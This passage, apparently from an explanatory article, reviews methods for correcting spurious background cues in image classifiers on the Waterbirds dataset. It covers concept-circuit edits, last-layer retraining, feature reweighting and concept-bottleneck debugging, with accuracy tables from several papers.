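| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
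| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combination clearly finds more important concepts than either of its parts. Random concepts are a weak comparison, since many of them are probably inactive in pictures of the class.

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct a classifier on the Waterbirds dataset. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier learns to use the background. The researchers built one circuit from pictures with water and another from pictures with land, then neutralised every concept that was in only one of the two. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%. SpLiCE, which removes words about land from the final embedding, reached 60%. The paper's advertised gain of 11.0% is the difference between 71% and 60% in percentage points, for one of the four combinations of bird and background.

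Accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Neutralising random concepts had the opposite effects: accuracy fell to 22% for the waterbirds and rose to 100% for the landbirds. An edit can thus improve accuracy for one group by making one answer more likely overall. Accuracy for landbirds on water would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. The choice of concepts may contribute to the problem, because most of the pictures with water show waterbirds. A concept for webbed feet could appear only in the water circuit, and the edit would then neutralise it along with the concepts for water.

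The transcoder edit and SITH's edits to attention heads reach cues that a last-layer edit can't. ClasSAE instead removes whole classes by acting on the final features.

### Retraining the last layer

A simpler correction is to keep the network but replace its head with a new one trained on held-out pictures. If those pictures include equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, the background no longer helps to predict the bird. Training the new head requires no concepts and can adjust every class weight at once. This should work because, according to *HSFM* (2026), the features often already contain the information about the bird, and the fault lies in how the classifier uses them.

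Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why retraining had also seemed to help on unbalanced pictures in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). On two image datasets and two text datasets, they varied the ratio of rare to common combinations from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining clearly improved accuracy in the worst group only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. The result was close to that of a whole network trained with the same balance.

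They first guessed that neural collapse biases the original head. But they found no strong evidence of collapse in the features during normal training, or even after more than three times the usual number of steps. This result makes collapsed class vectors less of a concern for networks like these, although it comes from measuring the features, not the angles between class weights.

Balancing usually requires someone to label the backgrounds. Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods Hill and colleagues examined, avoids this by giving each held-out picture a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the original classifier gave the correct class. With $\gamma = 4$, a picture with a probability of 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with 0.95. The pictures the classifier gets wrong often show the rare combinations, so this roughly balances the data.

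Retraining the head can't help if the network never learned to recognise the birds themselves. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) describes a method that changes the features instead. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on the usual Waterbirds dataset and 83.0% on a version where every training bird appears against its typical background.

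Concepts can still be useful in retraining. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to mark misleading concepts in two concept-based classifiers, then compared several ways of using the answers. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They retrained only the last layer of Post-hoc CBM, but retrained the whole network for PIP-Net.

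| Correction | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Remove the marked concepts | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Remove them and retrain | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Remove them and retrain with weighted pictures | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| The same, with some pictures also altered | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deleting the background concepts without retraining made Post-hoc CBM worse. It has only about 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect that it had relied mainly on those for the background and made little use of those for the birds. Ordinary retraining replaced the deleted concepts with other background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo".

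The weighted version uses the marked concepts to find informative pictures. It pairs each picture's scores for those concepts with its class, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the classes. A small classifier estimates the probability $\eta$ that a pair comes from the shuffled set, and the picture gets the weight $\eta/(1-\eta)$. A waterbird on grass looks like a shuffled pair, so it might have an $\eta$ of 0.8 and a weight of 4. If a waterbird on a beach has an $\eta$ of 0.2, its weight is 0.25.

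For Post-hoc CBM, the standard deviation between sessions was about 15 percentage points for both removal alone and weighted retraining. Weighted retraining still did better by over 40 points on average, and both methods started from the same marked concepts. For this classifier, knowing the misleading concepts helped far more in choosing what to train on than in deleting coefficients.
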